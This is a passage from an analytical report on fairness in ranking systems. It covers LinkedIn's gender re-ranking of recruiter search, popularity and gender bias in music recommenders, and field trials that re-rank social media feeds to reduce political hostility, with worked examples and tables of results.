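exposure = 1 / log₂(1 + rank)

The first four positions get exposure weights of 1.00, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. Suppose two men with predicted relevance of 0.90 and 0.89 take the first two places, and two women with 0.88 and 0.87 take the next two. The women's scores are only about 2% lower than the men's, but their combined exposure is 43% lower, at 0.93 compared with 1.63.

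The exposure formula is a convention and does not measure how recruiters behave. LinkedIn shows 25 candidates per page, so a recruiter has to open another page to see the candidate in position 26, yet the formula gives that candidate 99% of the exposure of the one in position 25. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) notes that items that stand out visually can also draw more attention than their position predicts.

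### Skew and the greedy algorithm

Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe the re-ranker they helped build at LinkedIn. Its target is for the top results to have the same proportions of men and women as the qualified pool, meaning everyone who matches the search. They measure the departure from this target with skew at k, where k is the number of results counted from the top:

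skew at k = ln(group's share of the top k ÷ group's target share)

Zero means the group has exactly its target share, and a negative number means it has less. Suppose six men and four women match a search, so the target for women is 40%. The highest scores belong to Tom (0.95), Bob (0.93), Carl (0.92), Dev (0.91), Eve (0.90) and Fay (0.88). Ranking by score puts one woman in the top five, so skew at 5 is ln(0.2 ÷ 0.4) = −0.69 for women and ln(0.8 ÷ 0.6) = 0.29 for men. The lower figure, −0.69, is the list's MinSkew. (Geyik and colleagues print −0.3 for a group with half its target share, which is the base-10 logarithm.)

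LinkedIn's algorithm, DetGreedy, fills the list from the top. At each position, it multiplies the position number by each group's target share. The result rounded down is the minimum number of candidates from that group required so far, and the result rounded up is the maximum. If a group would fall below its minimum without this place, DetGreedy picks that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, it picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group still below its maximum.

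| Position | Minimum women | Minimum men | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Tom | Highest score |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Bob | Highest remaining score |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Eve | Women below minimum |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | Carl | Highest remaining score |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | Fay | Women below minimum |

Skew at 5 is now zero for both groups. Fay has replaced Dev, who has a higher score. Men still hold the first two places, because 40% of two is 0.8, which rounds down to zero.

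Skew depends on the choice of k, so the paper also uses a measure of the whole list, normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence (NDKL). For the first i results, the divergence dᵢ is the sum over groups of share × ln(share ÷ target share). NDKL averages these divergences, giving each position the same weight as in the exposure formula:

NDKL = Σ [dᵢ / log₂(i + 1)] ÷ Σ [1 / log₂(i + 1)]

For the five places in the example, re-ranking lowers NDKL from 0.46 to 0.29, and nearly all of that 0.29 comes from the first two places. A list that matched the target at every position would score zero. NDKL does not show which group is under-represented.

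With two or three groups, DetGreedy always meets the minimums if there are enough candidates, but with four or more it can fail. Suppose two groups have targets of 34% each and two have targets of 16% each. If candidates from the smaller groups have the highest scores, each of those groups takes one of the first two places. Both larger groups must then have a candidate in the top three, but only one place is left. This would matter if LinkedIn wanted to balance gender and race together. Geyik and colleagues offer three alternatives, one of which provably always meets the minimums. In their simulations, DetGreedy kept high-scoring candidates nearer the top than the alternatives did.

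### The 2018 test

LinkedIn tested DetGreedy for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users, with a random half receiving re-ranked results.

| | Ranked by score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew, top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |

A search was representative if neither gender fell below its minimum at any position. Based on the MinSkew figures, the under-represented gender rose from about 77% of its target share to 99%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number of positive replies changed by no more than 1%, and neither change was statistically significant. LinkedIn then extended re-ranking to all Recruiter users.

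The figures in the table mostly show that the software did what LinkedIn programmed it to do. The lack of measurable harm to recruiters is more informative, but the published results give only the total number of messages, not how many went to women. Every reported figure would be the same if recruiters had skipped the women whom re-ranking moved up and written to the same men as before.

### Definitions that conflict

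LinkedIn's target treats everyone who matches a search as equally qualified, whatever their score. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, describe exposure as a resource to allocate. One version of their approach gives each group exposure in proportion to its merit, measured by predicted relevance. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) says this gives candidates only as much exposure as they "deserve".

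The two rules can require different lists. Suppose two men with scores of 0.9 and two women with scores of 0.3 match a search. LinkedIn's rule requires one woman in the first two places. Under the merit rule, the men should get 75% of the exposure. The closest possible list puts both men first, which gives them 64%, but LinkedIn's rule forbids that list. The better choice depends on whether the scores are right. If the women are as suitable as the men, the merit rule gives them too little exposure because the scores are wrong.

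When scores are nearly equal, the merit rule is stricter than LinkedIn's. In the earlier four-person example, the order man, woman, man, woman satisfies LinkedIn's rule but gives the women 29% less exposure than the men.

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply the merit principle to individuals over many searches. Someone has to come first in every list, so a single list cannot give equally relevant people equal exposure, but a series of lists can. Suppose Tom, Bob, Eve and Fay are equally relevant to a search that runs twice:

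- first list: Tom, Eve, Fay, Bob
- second list: Eve, Tom, Bob, Fay

Both lists satisfy LinkedIn's rule, and over the two searches men and women get the same total exposure, 2.56 for each group. But Tom and Eve get 1.63 each while Bob and Fay get 0.93 each, so the 43% gap from the first example is now between people of the same gender.

### LinkedIn's later changes

*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a framework that uses a fourth definition, predictive parity, by default for recruiter search. Predictive parity requires candidates with the same score to have the same outcomes on average, whatever their group. A list with every woman at the bottom can meet this standard if the scores are accurate. The paper acknowledges that predictive parity may preserve the status quo and calls this "a *conscious choice*".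 It classes the 2018 re-ranker under "product equity", a separate set of measures for making outcomes more equal.

Those measures also include an option to hide candidates' names and photos, and "diversity nudges", which *Corporate America is still too male* (Thier, 2022) reported when they launched. The nudges alert recruiters when the gender balance of their talent pool is uneven, and LinkedIn can suggest broader search criteria. Since 2020 the company has also checked product changes for their effects on inequality (Kahn, 2020, *LinkedIn tries to improve equality across its site*).

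LinkedIn also sells Hiring Assistant, an AI agent that finds candidates for recruiters. Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn updates its AI-powered hiring bot*, reports that the version released in September draws on a recruiter's past hires and indicates how receptive each candidate may be, based partly on how they respond to messages. Either feature could favour men. A recruiter who has mostly hired men may get more candidates with similar careers. An earlier LinkedIn system that ranked people partly on how likely they were to apply or reply referred more men than women, according to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* (2021).

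### An outside audit in 2025

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) carried out what they believe is the first independent audit of LinkedIn's recruiter search, *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*. They collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches, using the cheaper Recruiter Lite and inferring gender from first names. Average MinSkew was −0.360 for the top 25 and −0.213 for the top 100, which means the under-represented gender had about 70% and 81% of its target share, respectively. The top-100 figure is much closer to LinkedIn's 2018 result without re-ranking (−0.259) than to its result with re-ranking (−0.011).

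MinSkew somewhat overstates the problem because it always uses the skew of the worse-off group, so it averages below zero even when the order is random. For a large pool that is half women, a random order would give an average MinSkew of about −0.19 in the top 25 and −0.09 in the top 100. The direction of the skew is better evidence of a real imbalance. Women were under-represented in the first 25 results in nearly all searches for specific positions, and this pattern remained after the researchers corrected for rounding.

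The comparison with 2018 is still rough. Recruiter Lite hides some candidates, and for searches by general job title the researchers saw only the first 200 results, so they had to estimate the target.

It is unclear whether LinkedIn still uses the re-ranker. Behzad and colleagues think it probably uses something similar, because the imbalance shrinks further down the list. But the imbalance would shrink even without re-ranking, since a list that includes the whole pool must have the pool's proportions. Six of the eight searches with the most complete data returned fewer than 200 people.

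The audit also included repeated searches over five days. Women dropped out of the top 25 and top 50 about 7 percentage points more often than men. Behzad and colleagues treat this as a disadvantage, because a recruiter who returns the next day is less likely to find the same woman. LinkedIn's rule does not prevent it, since one woman can replace another without changing the proportions. Some turnover could even be fairer under Biega and colleagues' definition, because it shares the top places among more women. Behzad and colleagues could not tell whether people disappeared because someone hired them or because the ranking changed.

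### Labels, pools and scores

Re-ranking candidates by gender requires knowing everyone's gender, which LinkedIn's 2018 system inferred using two categories. If it labeled a woman as a man, she competed for the men's places. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues reject adjusting scores with group labels that LinkedIn has deliberately blurred for privacy, because the company would knowingly give some people the wrong score. Inferred gender has much the same drawback, since some of the labels will be wrong.

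Race is harder to infer, as Meta's advert system also showed. According to Behzad and colleagues, only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race or ethnicity to the company. When the researchers used software to infer race from names, its labels matched those of human labellers only 65.5% of the time.

Even with perfect labels, the re-ranker bases its target on the pool the search produces. Suppose 40% of the people who could do a job are women, but the recruiter asks for ten years without a career break, and only 20% of the candidates who match are women. The re-ranker's target will then be 20%. A nudge to broaden the criteria could help, but Behzad and colleagues never saw one in their searches.

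The scores can be biased too. In People Also Viewed, a LinkedIn feature that recommends profiles, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues found that women formed more connections than men with the same score, so the women's scores were too low. A re-ranker can still give women their share of places, but it keeps the women in the same order relative to each other. If people who rarely answer recruiters get lower scores, the women who move up will be those who answer most often.

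### Whom employers choose

A fairer ranking helps candidates only if it changes whom employers contact or hire. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) tested this in a large simulated hiring study using data from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring freelancers. Fair rankings, including those produced by DetGreedy, generally led participants to choose more people from under-represented groups, but the effect depended heavily on the job and on the candidates' profiles.

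Professional recruiters may respond less to rank than the exposure formula implies. A study led by Mona Sloane, described in NYU Tandon's *LinkedIn Recruiter needs a ‘nutrition label,’ researchers say*, called for LinkedIn to disclose the criteria behind its results. HR Dive reports that the recruiters in the study usually double-checked the results rather than blindly trusting LinkedIn's order. If they read far enough to find good candidates lower in the list, re-ranking will change their choices less. LinkedIn could measure the effect of re-ranking on its own customers by comparing how many messages women received in each half of the 2018 test.

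## Popularity and gender bias in music recommendation

Musicians compete for places in a ranked list much as job candidates do. Streaming services usually pay them according to how much people listen, so a low rank costs them money.

A good recommender will often suggest popular songs because many people like them. Popularity bias means recommending them more often than users' tastes warrant. *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (2025) gives an example from the Amazon-Music dataset, where the most popular 20% of items made up 43.3% of users' choices but 75.8% of one common model's recommendations. The paper's correction reduced their share of recommendations to 55.5%.

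*Evolution of Popularity Bias* (2022) identifies three causes of popularity bias. Some items naturally have larger audiences. Models also tend to rank items with more clicks higher, even when a user would like a less-clicked item just as much. The third cause is a feedback loop that increases this bias each time a company retrains its model.

### Metrics that disagree

Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, review the usual metrics, which include these four:

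- Average popularity is the mean number of past plays of the recommended songs.
- Catalogue coverage is the share of all songs that the system recommends to at least one user.
- The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the system divides its recommendations among songs. It is zero if every song gets the same number and approaches one if a single song in a large catalogue gets them all.
- Popularity lift measures calibration to the user's history. It is the average popularity of the user's recommendations minus that of the user's history, divided by the latter.

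Suppose a service has four songs, with 1,000, 800, 120 and 80 plays, and recommends two songs to each of two listeners, Nia and Leo. The songs in Nia's history average 900 plays, and those in Leo's average 100.

| Recommendations | Average popularity | Coverage | Gini | Nia's lift | Leo's lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits for both | 900 | 50% | 0.5 | 0% | +800% |
| Obscure songs for both | 100 | 50% | 0.5 | −89% | 0% |
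| Hits for Nia, obscure songs for Leo | 500 | 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Obscure songs for Nia, hits for Leo | 500 | 100% | 0 | −89% | +800% |

Average popularity is four-fifths lower in the second row than in the third, an apparent improvement, but coverage is halved and Nia gets music she doesn't usually play. The last two rows have identical scores on the first three metrics, although the recommendations in the last row suit neither listener.

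Popularity lift compares only averages, so someone who likes both superstars and unknowns could be recommended nothing but moderately popular songs and still have a lift of zero. Schirmer and colleagues therefore compare the full distribution of song popularity in a user's history and recommendations. If 80% of the songs in the history have fewer than 500 plays, about 80% of the recommended songs should too.

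Lift also does not count repeat plays, which matter more for music than for films, as *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) points out. A listener who plays one hit 100 times and ten obscure songs once each would look like a fan of obscure music. The same study found that on Last.fm, a site that logs what people listen to, the users least interested in popular artists got the least accurate recommendations.

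*Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (Lesota, Melchiorre et al., 2021) also used Last.fm data and found that most of the algorithms tested amplified popularity bias for women listeners. Those that amplified it less were not necessarily less accurate.

But recommenders don't always favour popular items. Schirmer and colleagues tested a standard model on film and beer ratings, though not on music, and found that it tended to recommend items less popular than those in users' histories.

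### Three rounds of a feedback loop

Retraining can make listeners behave more alike even if their tastes never change, so this loop differs from the preference shifts described in the section on YouTube and TikTok. Suppose 100 listeners each play one pop or jazz song a day, and 60 of them prefer pop. The other 40 prefer jazz, ten of them by 1 point of enjoyment, ten by 2, ten by 3 and ten by 4.

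Each night the service retrains on that day's plays and boosts pop by 1 point for every 20 plays by which pop led. Jazz fans play jazz only if they prefer it by more points than the boost.

| Round | Push for pop | Pop plays | Jazz plays | Chance that two listeners play the same genre | Enjoyment lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recommendations | 0 | 60 | 40 | 52% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 70 | 30 | 58% | 10 |
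| 2 | 2 | 80 | 20 | 68% | 30 |
| 3 | 3 | 90 | 10 | 82% | 60 |

After three rounds, the data suggest that 90 listeners prefer pop, although 40 still prefer jazz. Only the jazz fans lose out, and their loss does not show up in the total number of plays.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this process with 100 users and several kinds of recommender. Users were more likely to choose items near the top of the list. The researchers measured the similarity between two users with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items both have chosen by the number at least one of them has chosen. Two people who have each played ten songs, five of them in common, score 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33.

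They compared the other systems with an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes. When they trained the systems only once, users briefly became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender. With retraining every round, all but a random recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did, and the effect grew each round without a matching gain in utility (how much users benefited from their choices). Users with lower utility also tended to be more like their nearest neighbours.

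Recommenders had little chance to help in the simulation because users already knew, on average, 98% of an item's value to them. Simulated users also never chose the same item twice, unlike most music listeners.

More recent work also finds a narrowing effect. Barlacchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated feedback loops with retail and music data and found that diversity fell with every model. *Stay or Stray* (2026) analyzed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform and found that users who left had tended to click on items lower in their lists, which the paper interprets as a sign of niche tastes. If so, their departure would make the service's training data more mainstream.

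### Listening on Spotify

In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) studied more than 100 million users who played songs about 70 billion times in four weeks of July 2019. The team, most of whom worked at Spotify, used 850 million playlists to build a map in which songs that often appear together sit close to each other. They then measured how spread out each person's songs were on the map. This measures variety rather than popularity, so someone who plays only obscure techno would score as narrow.

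Nearly everyone chose more varied songs for themselves than algorithms and curated playlists supplied. Users whose listening became more varied over a year also shifted away from algorithms and curated playlists. Among people who listened a similar amount, those with varied tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify within a year. Free users with varied tastes were up to 35 percentage points more likely to subscribe.

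These are correlations. People may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same, and keen music fans may both explore more and keep paying. The researchers also ran a randomised experiment, but it tested which recommendations worked for whom, not whether recommendations narrow anyone's listening. Ranking by relevance helped people with broad and narrow tastes, but it mattered more for those with narrow tastes.

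### Where the first woman appears

Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) focused on gender in *Break the Loop* after interviews with nine musicians, seven of them men. The musicians mostly opposed steering listeners towards particular genres, but all agreed that services should promote women's music. Some suggested doing so gradually, so that listeners wouldn't object.

The researchers then trained a widely used algorithm on Last.fm data covering more than a billion plays. They looked up the gender of solo artists in a public music database and identified 15,055 women and 49,690 men. After they removed users and artists with little data, 112,291 users and 33,325 artists remained.

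Women made up 25.4% of the artists recommended, almost exactly their share of users' past listening (25.3%). But the first woman appeared at position 6.8 on average and the first man at 0.6, counting the top of the list as zero. In random lists, the averages were 3.3 and 0.3.

The gap probably comes partly from differences between listeners, not only from the algorithm ranking women low. Suppose half of all users get long lists that are 45% women, and half get lists that are 6% women. Even in random order, the first woman would appear on average at position 1.2 in the first kind of list and 15.7 in the second, or 8.4 across all users. Concentrating women in some users' lists also delays the first man, and the algorithm did place the first man later than random lists did. If it had only moved women down, the first man would have appeared earlier.

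The proposed remedy moves every man down by λ places. To study its long-term effect, Ferraro and colleagues assumed that every user played all ten recommended artists, retrained the algorithm on the result and repeated this 20 times. With λ at 7, the first man and first woman ended up at similar positions. The cost in accuracy, measured by how well the top ten matched artists users had actually played, rose with the penalty:

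| Places men move down (λ) | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 15.0% |

The paper says that λ = 7 achieves a good balance, but that claim concerns only the first positions in the recommendations. At that setting, women's share of all recommendations rose by only about 2 percentage points, to roughly 27%. At λ = 20 it rose by a little over 6 points, still far short of the 50% that some of the musicians wanted.

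Part of the long-run result follows from assuming that users play whatever the system recommends. Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer, in *It's Not You, It's Me*, later simulated different ways of choosing songs and found that the re-ranking method affected gender fairness over time more than how users chose. This makes the assumption less worrying, though real listeners might still skip the songs that the penalty moves up.

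### Three remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy for popularity bias is to penalise popular items. Schirmer and colleagues tested a baseline that divides each item's score by 1 + α × popularity, where popularity is the item's play count as a fraction of the most-played item's. With α at 1, the most-played song loses half its score and a song with 1% as many plays loses about 1%. The drawback is that this also demotes hits for users who like them. Schirmer and colleagues' own method adjusts the model for each user, towards or away from popular items, depending on the user's history.

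The survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) describes a live test of re-ranking recommendations to match each user's usual mix of popular and obscure items. The re-ranking promoted less popular items without lowering the click rate. In a separate user study on music, differences in popularity affected what participants chose but did not significantly affect their satisfaction.

A second remedy adjusts the training data for how often each song was shown, by dividing each play by the probability that the system showed the song. Suppose a service with 1,000 users shows a hit to 80% of them and gets 80 plays, and shows an obscure song to 2% and gets 3 plays. The corrected counts are 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 for the hit and 3 ÷ 0.02 = 150 for the obscure song, so the obscure song looks more appealing after the correction.

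But each play of the obscure song counts for 50, so two fewer plays would have reversed the result. The method also provides no information about songs the system never shows. Chaney and colleagues found in a preliminary simulation that weighting could make users less alike and raise their utility. In *Breaking the Loop*, Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried weighting at YouTube Music, but training was too unstable for a live test even after they capped the weights.

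The third remedy, structured exploration, collects better data from the start. Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025), in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, model a new platform where everyone agrees on which creators are best. Users follow the first creator they see, and after that only creators better than those they already follow. To cancel out the resulting advantage of being shown first, the platform shows every pair of creators, in both orders, to equal numbers of users.

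Three creators form six ordered pairs. If the platform shows each pair to a different user, the best creator ends up with four followers, the second-best with three and the worst with two, which is the correct order. After this exploration stage, the platform can use any recommender. In simulations with 100 creators, the worst-off creator finished at least as high as their quality deserved in at most 58% of runs without the exploration stage and in at least 80% with it. Adding the stage did not make users less satisfied.

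The method would be hard to use on a music service. Ferraro and colleagues' 33,325 artists would form 1.1 billion ordered pairs, each needing at least one new listener, and listeners don't agree on who is best. The method also works poorly once a platform has data on past users. In simulations that started from real film ratings, its advantage was gone when the researchers included about 5% of the past data. With more data, ranking by popularity was fairer.

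### Live tests

Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations or from old listening records, which reflect what an earlier recommender showed. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) screened 347 papers and found only 24 studies that tested remedies over several rounds of simulation or on live users.

*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reports a live test on a news site in which personalised recommendations were for less popular items, on average, than the control group's. Personalisation can therefore reduce popularity bias if it replaces a method that favours popular items even more.

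The broadest live comparison for music is Ranganathan and colleagues' test of six changes to the YouTube Music homepage. Each ran for two weeks and reached millions of visitors a day. For each, the table shows the change in engagement with three kinds of music, in engagement on the homepage overall, and in the variety of artists. Asterisks mark results that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

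| Change | Released in past day | Released in past week | New to the listener | Artist variety | Whole homepage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boost recent releases | −0.7%* | −0.7%* | −0.3%* | −0.1%* | −0.3% |
| Mix items of different ages | +1.2%* | +0.4%* | −0.1%* | −1.2% | +0.1%* |
| Give recent data more weight | −3.3%* | −0.9%* | +0.9% | −0.3% | +0.1%* |
| Correct for position | +0.4%* | −3.4% | +4.7% | +0.8% | 0.0%* |
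| Boost items the model is unsure about | +7.8% | +3.3% | 0.0%* | −1.0% | −0.1%* |
| Train harder on those items | +4.3% | +0.8%* | −1.5% | +0.2% | −0.4% |

Boosting recent releases worked for a few days before the rest of the system cancelled out the effect. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback loop, in which the model learned that users were seeing the boosted songs without clicking on them. But the homepage also has rules that demote overexposed items and react faster than the model, and the test can't separate the two effects.

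The position correction reduced popularity bias the most. During training, a small add-on to the model learns how much an item's position and the user's device affect clicks, and engineers remove the add-on before the model ranks anything. The correction gave the least-shown 20% of items 9.2% more appearances and helped listeners find music that was new to them. But it hurt new releases, some of which had benefited from their artists' popularity. It also changed the scale of the model's scores, so engineers would have to retune other parts of the system.

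The two changes based on uncertainty look best for new releases, but some of their gains may not come from using the uncertainty estimates. Adding the component that estimates uncertainty, without using its estimates in the ranking, raised engagement with day-old releases by 5.3%, and the researchers can't explain why. Training harder on uncertain items did no better, and the boost's 7.8% gain is not clearly different from 5.3%.

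Two weeks is too short to show whether listeners' tastes broaden or whether more listeners stay. The published results also don't break down artists by gender, and reducing popularity bias would not necessarily help women. In Ferraro and colleagues' data, recommending the most popular tracks to everyone raised women's share of recommended tracks from 29% to 67% but cut the number of different tracks by women from 18,825 to 130. Penalizing popular tracks could therefore bring many more women into the recommendations and still lower women's share of them.

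## Re-ranking feeds for values other than engagement

A platform that stops ranking by engagement could return to a chronological feed, or it could rank posts by whether they calm political hostility, whether users say they were worth their time, or how well they fit values the user has picked. *Consensus or conflict?*, a 2026 review of research on recommenders and polarisation, found that studies of redesigned systems mostly measure what the new ranking shows people rather than whether polarisation falls. Three recent field trials also surveyed users.

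### Reordering a feed in the browser

When someone opens X in a web browser, X's server sends the browser a batch of posts to display. A browser extension, a small program that the user installs, can intercept the batch before it appears and send it to a server run by researchers, which scores the posts and returns them in a new order. The extension needs no permission from the platform, and a news release on EurekAlert! compares it to an ad blocker. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide for researchers who want to build such an extension.

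Researchers choose at random whose feeds to reorder, so they can attribute later differences between the groups to the new order. The control group's posts make the same round trip, so the delay is the same for both groups. Both groups' posts come from the platform's own ranking, so a change by the platform, such as Meta's emergency measures in 2020, would reach both.

The method works only in desktop browsers, while most people use social media on their phones. Researchers can rearrange only what the platform has already selected, unless they add posts of their own. Like the earlier feed experiments, these trials do not capture effects on publishers or on participants' friends.

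### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used an extension to change how much political hostility people saw on X. Science published the study in 2025. A language model picked out the political posts and checked each for eight features:

- partisan animosity
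- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- social distance from the other side
- biased judgement of politicised facts

A post with at least four of these counted as hostile. Before the intervention, about a third of the political posts that participants saw met this standard, which amounted to 10.6% of all posts.

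The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who took part for ten days in the summer of 2024. The extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a random half of the 727 people in one experiment. In the other experiment, it gave a random half of the 529 people extra hostile posts that fitted their own politics, taken from other participants' feeds.

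The table compares each treated group with its control group. Warmth, anger and sadness are on scales from 0 to 100, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the trial | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
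| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) | +4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |

Piccardi and colleagues equate the change in warmth after the trial with about three years of rising partisan hostility in the United States. This comparison describes the size of the change but not how long it lasts. Participants answered the final survey the day after the trial ended, when the effects on emotions were no longer detectable.

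The two treatments differed greatly in size. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile, so the first treatment removed about 15 hostile posts a day and the second added about four. Yet the effects on warmth were similar. Adding a hostile post may have a larger effect than removing one, or the true effects of the two treatments may differ, which the wide confidence intervals allow.

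Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that "we didn't remove anything" because of concerns about censorship. But the treatment cut exposure by 91%, so for most readers, demoting a post had almost the same effect as deleting it. A better defence is that every ranking demotes some posts, and the researchers published the criteria for this one.

Those criteria are open to dispute. The view that one's party should refuse to compromise is an ordinary political opinion, though a post expressing only that view would not meet the four-feature threshold for demotion. The treatment worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans, but this doesn't show that it demoted posts by Democrats and Republicans equally.

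The effect on engagement with X is unclear. In the 2024 version of the paper, reranking had no statistically significant effect on time spent, number of sessions, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published version, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. In the 2024 version, that group liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. The trial was too small to show whether these differences were real, but if they were, X would lose about a sixth of its likes and over a third of its reposts.

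### Bridging

A platform can use bridging, which promotes posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide, instead of demoting hostile ones. Suppose 100 Reds and 100 Blues see two posts. An attack on a Blue politician gets 90 likes from Reds and 2 from Blues, while a post about volunteers cleaning up after a flood gets 40 from each side. Ranked by total likes, the attack comes first, by 92 to 80. A simple bridging score would count only the likes from whichever side gave fewer, so the flood post would come first, by 40 to 2.

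X and Polis, a tool for large online discussions, have used bridging algorithms with varying success, according to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024). That study instead reordered comments under news stories by qualities of their wording. Readers found the comments more respectful, trustworthy and interesting when constructive or curious ones came first.

Outside researchers usually can't see which party's supporters liked a post, so they rely on the post's wording or on a model's prediction of who would like it. The largest field trial so far used both.

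### Six months on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 users to one of the rankers or to a control group. Three of the rankers came from a competition judged by academics. The researchers chose the other two, which use classifiers built by Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw helped fund those two, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

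The table shows the effect on affective polarisation, combining feelings about each party with how comfortable people are having friends in it.

| Ranker | What it does | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts whose wording shows qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same and moves down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
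| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones in which liberals sound conservative, or the reverse | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones a language model expects the average Republican and the average Democrat to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Adds stories on the user's topics from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, and the average effect was −0.027 SD. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the project's summary, says the trial lacked the statistical power to tell the rankers apart. The table therefore doesn't show that bridging works only if the ranker also demotes toxic posts.

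The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other party, each on a scale from 0 to 100, narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues call this similar to the 2.1-degree change in Piccardi and colleagues' trial, but the figure from that trial measures only warmth towards the other party. Part of the 1.5-degree change came from people cooling towards their own party, so their warmth towards the other party rose by less than 1.5 degrees.

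The statistical evidence is also modest. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance, and in ten independent tests of a treatment that does nothing, at least one result would pass the usual 5% threshold about 40% of the time. The polarisation result passed that threshold but, judging by the reported significance levels, not the stricter 1% one. Piccardi and colleagues found a change in the same direction, which makes the result more believable. General trust in other people also rose, by 1.7 points out of 100. The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy across party lines, support for political violence or, even with Add News, knowledge of the news.

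Other methods of reducing polarisation have larger effects. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which the average effect was 5.4 degrees. Most of those methods were one-off exercises, whereas a platform can apply a new ranking to everyone and leave it running.

Participants with the new rankings spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The claim in the paper's subtitle of less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement" therefore holds only for X. Even there, Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to bridging, significantly reduced time on the platform.

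Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 SD. The decline came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both showed posts from accounts that users didn't follow, and Stray and colleagues suggest that these may have displaced posts people valued. If so, the extra seconds on X may not have benefited users, who may have scrolled further to find what they came for. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, too, longer sessions don't necessarily mean that users are better off.

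Of the 17,095 people who had installed the extension, 9,386 were in the sample and only 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the groups, so the comparison is probably fair. But people who keep a research extension for months may not react like everyone else.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, because it would also change phone feeds and reward publishers for more constructive posts. That is plausible, given what political parties told Facebook about its 2018 formula. But publishers could also learn to write posts that a classifier rates as compassionate even though they aren't. The researchers had a similar problem with a classifier for "nuance", which they had to drop because it mostly detected long comments.

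### Turning down the loudest users on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network that resembles X, lets outsiders build complete feeds for its users. A team led by William Brady used this to test three rankings on 2,000 active American users during the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the feeds:

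- an engagement-based feed, modelled on those of the major platforms
- a chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduces the influence of extreme users and people who post a great deal

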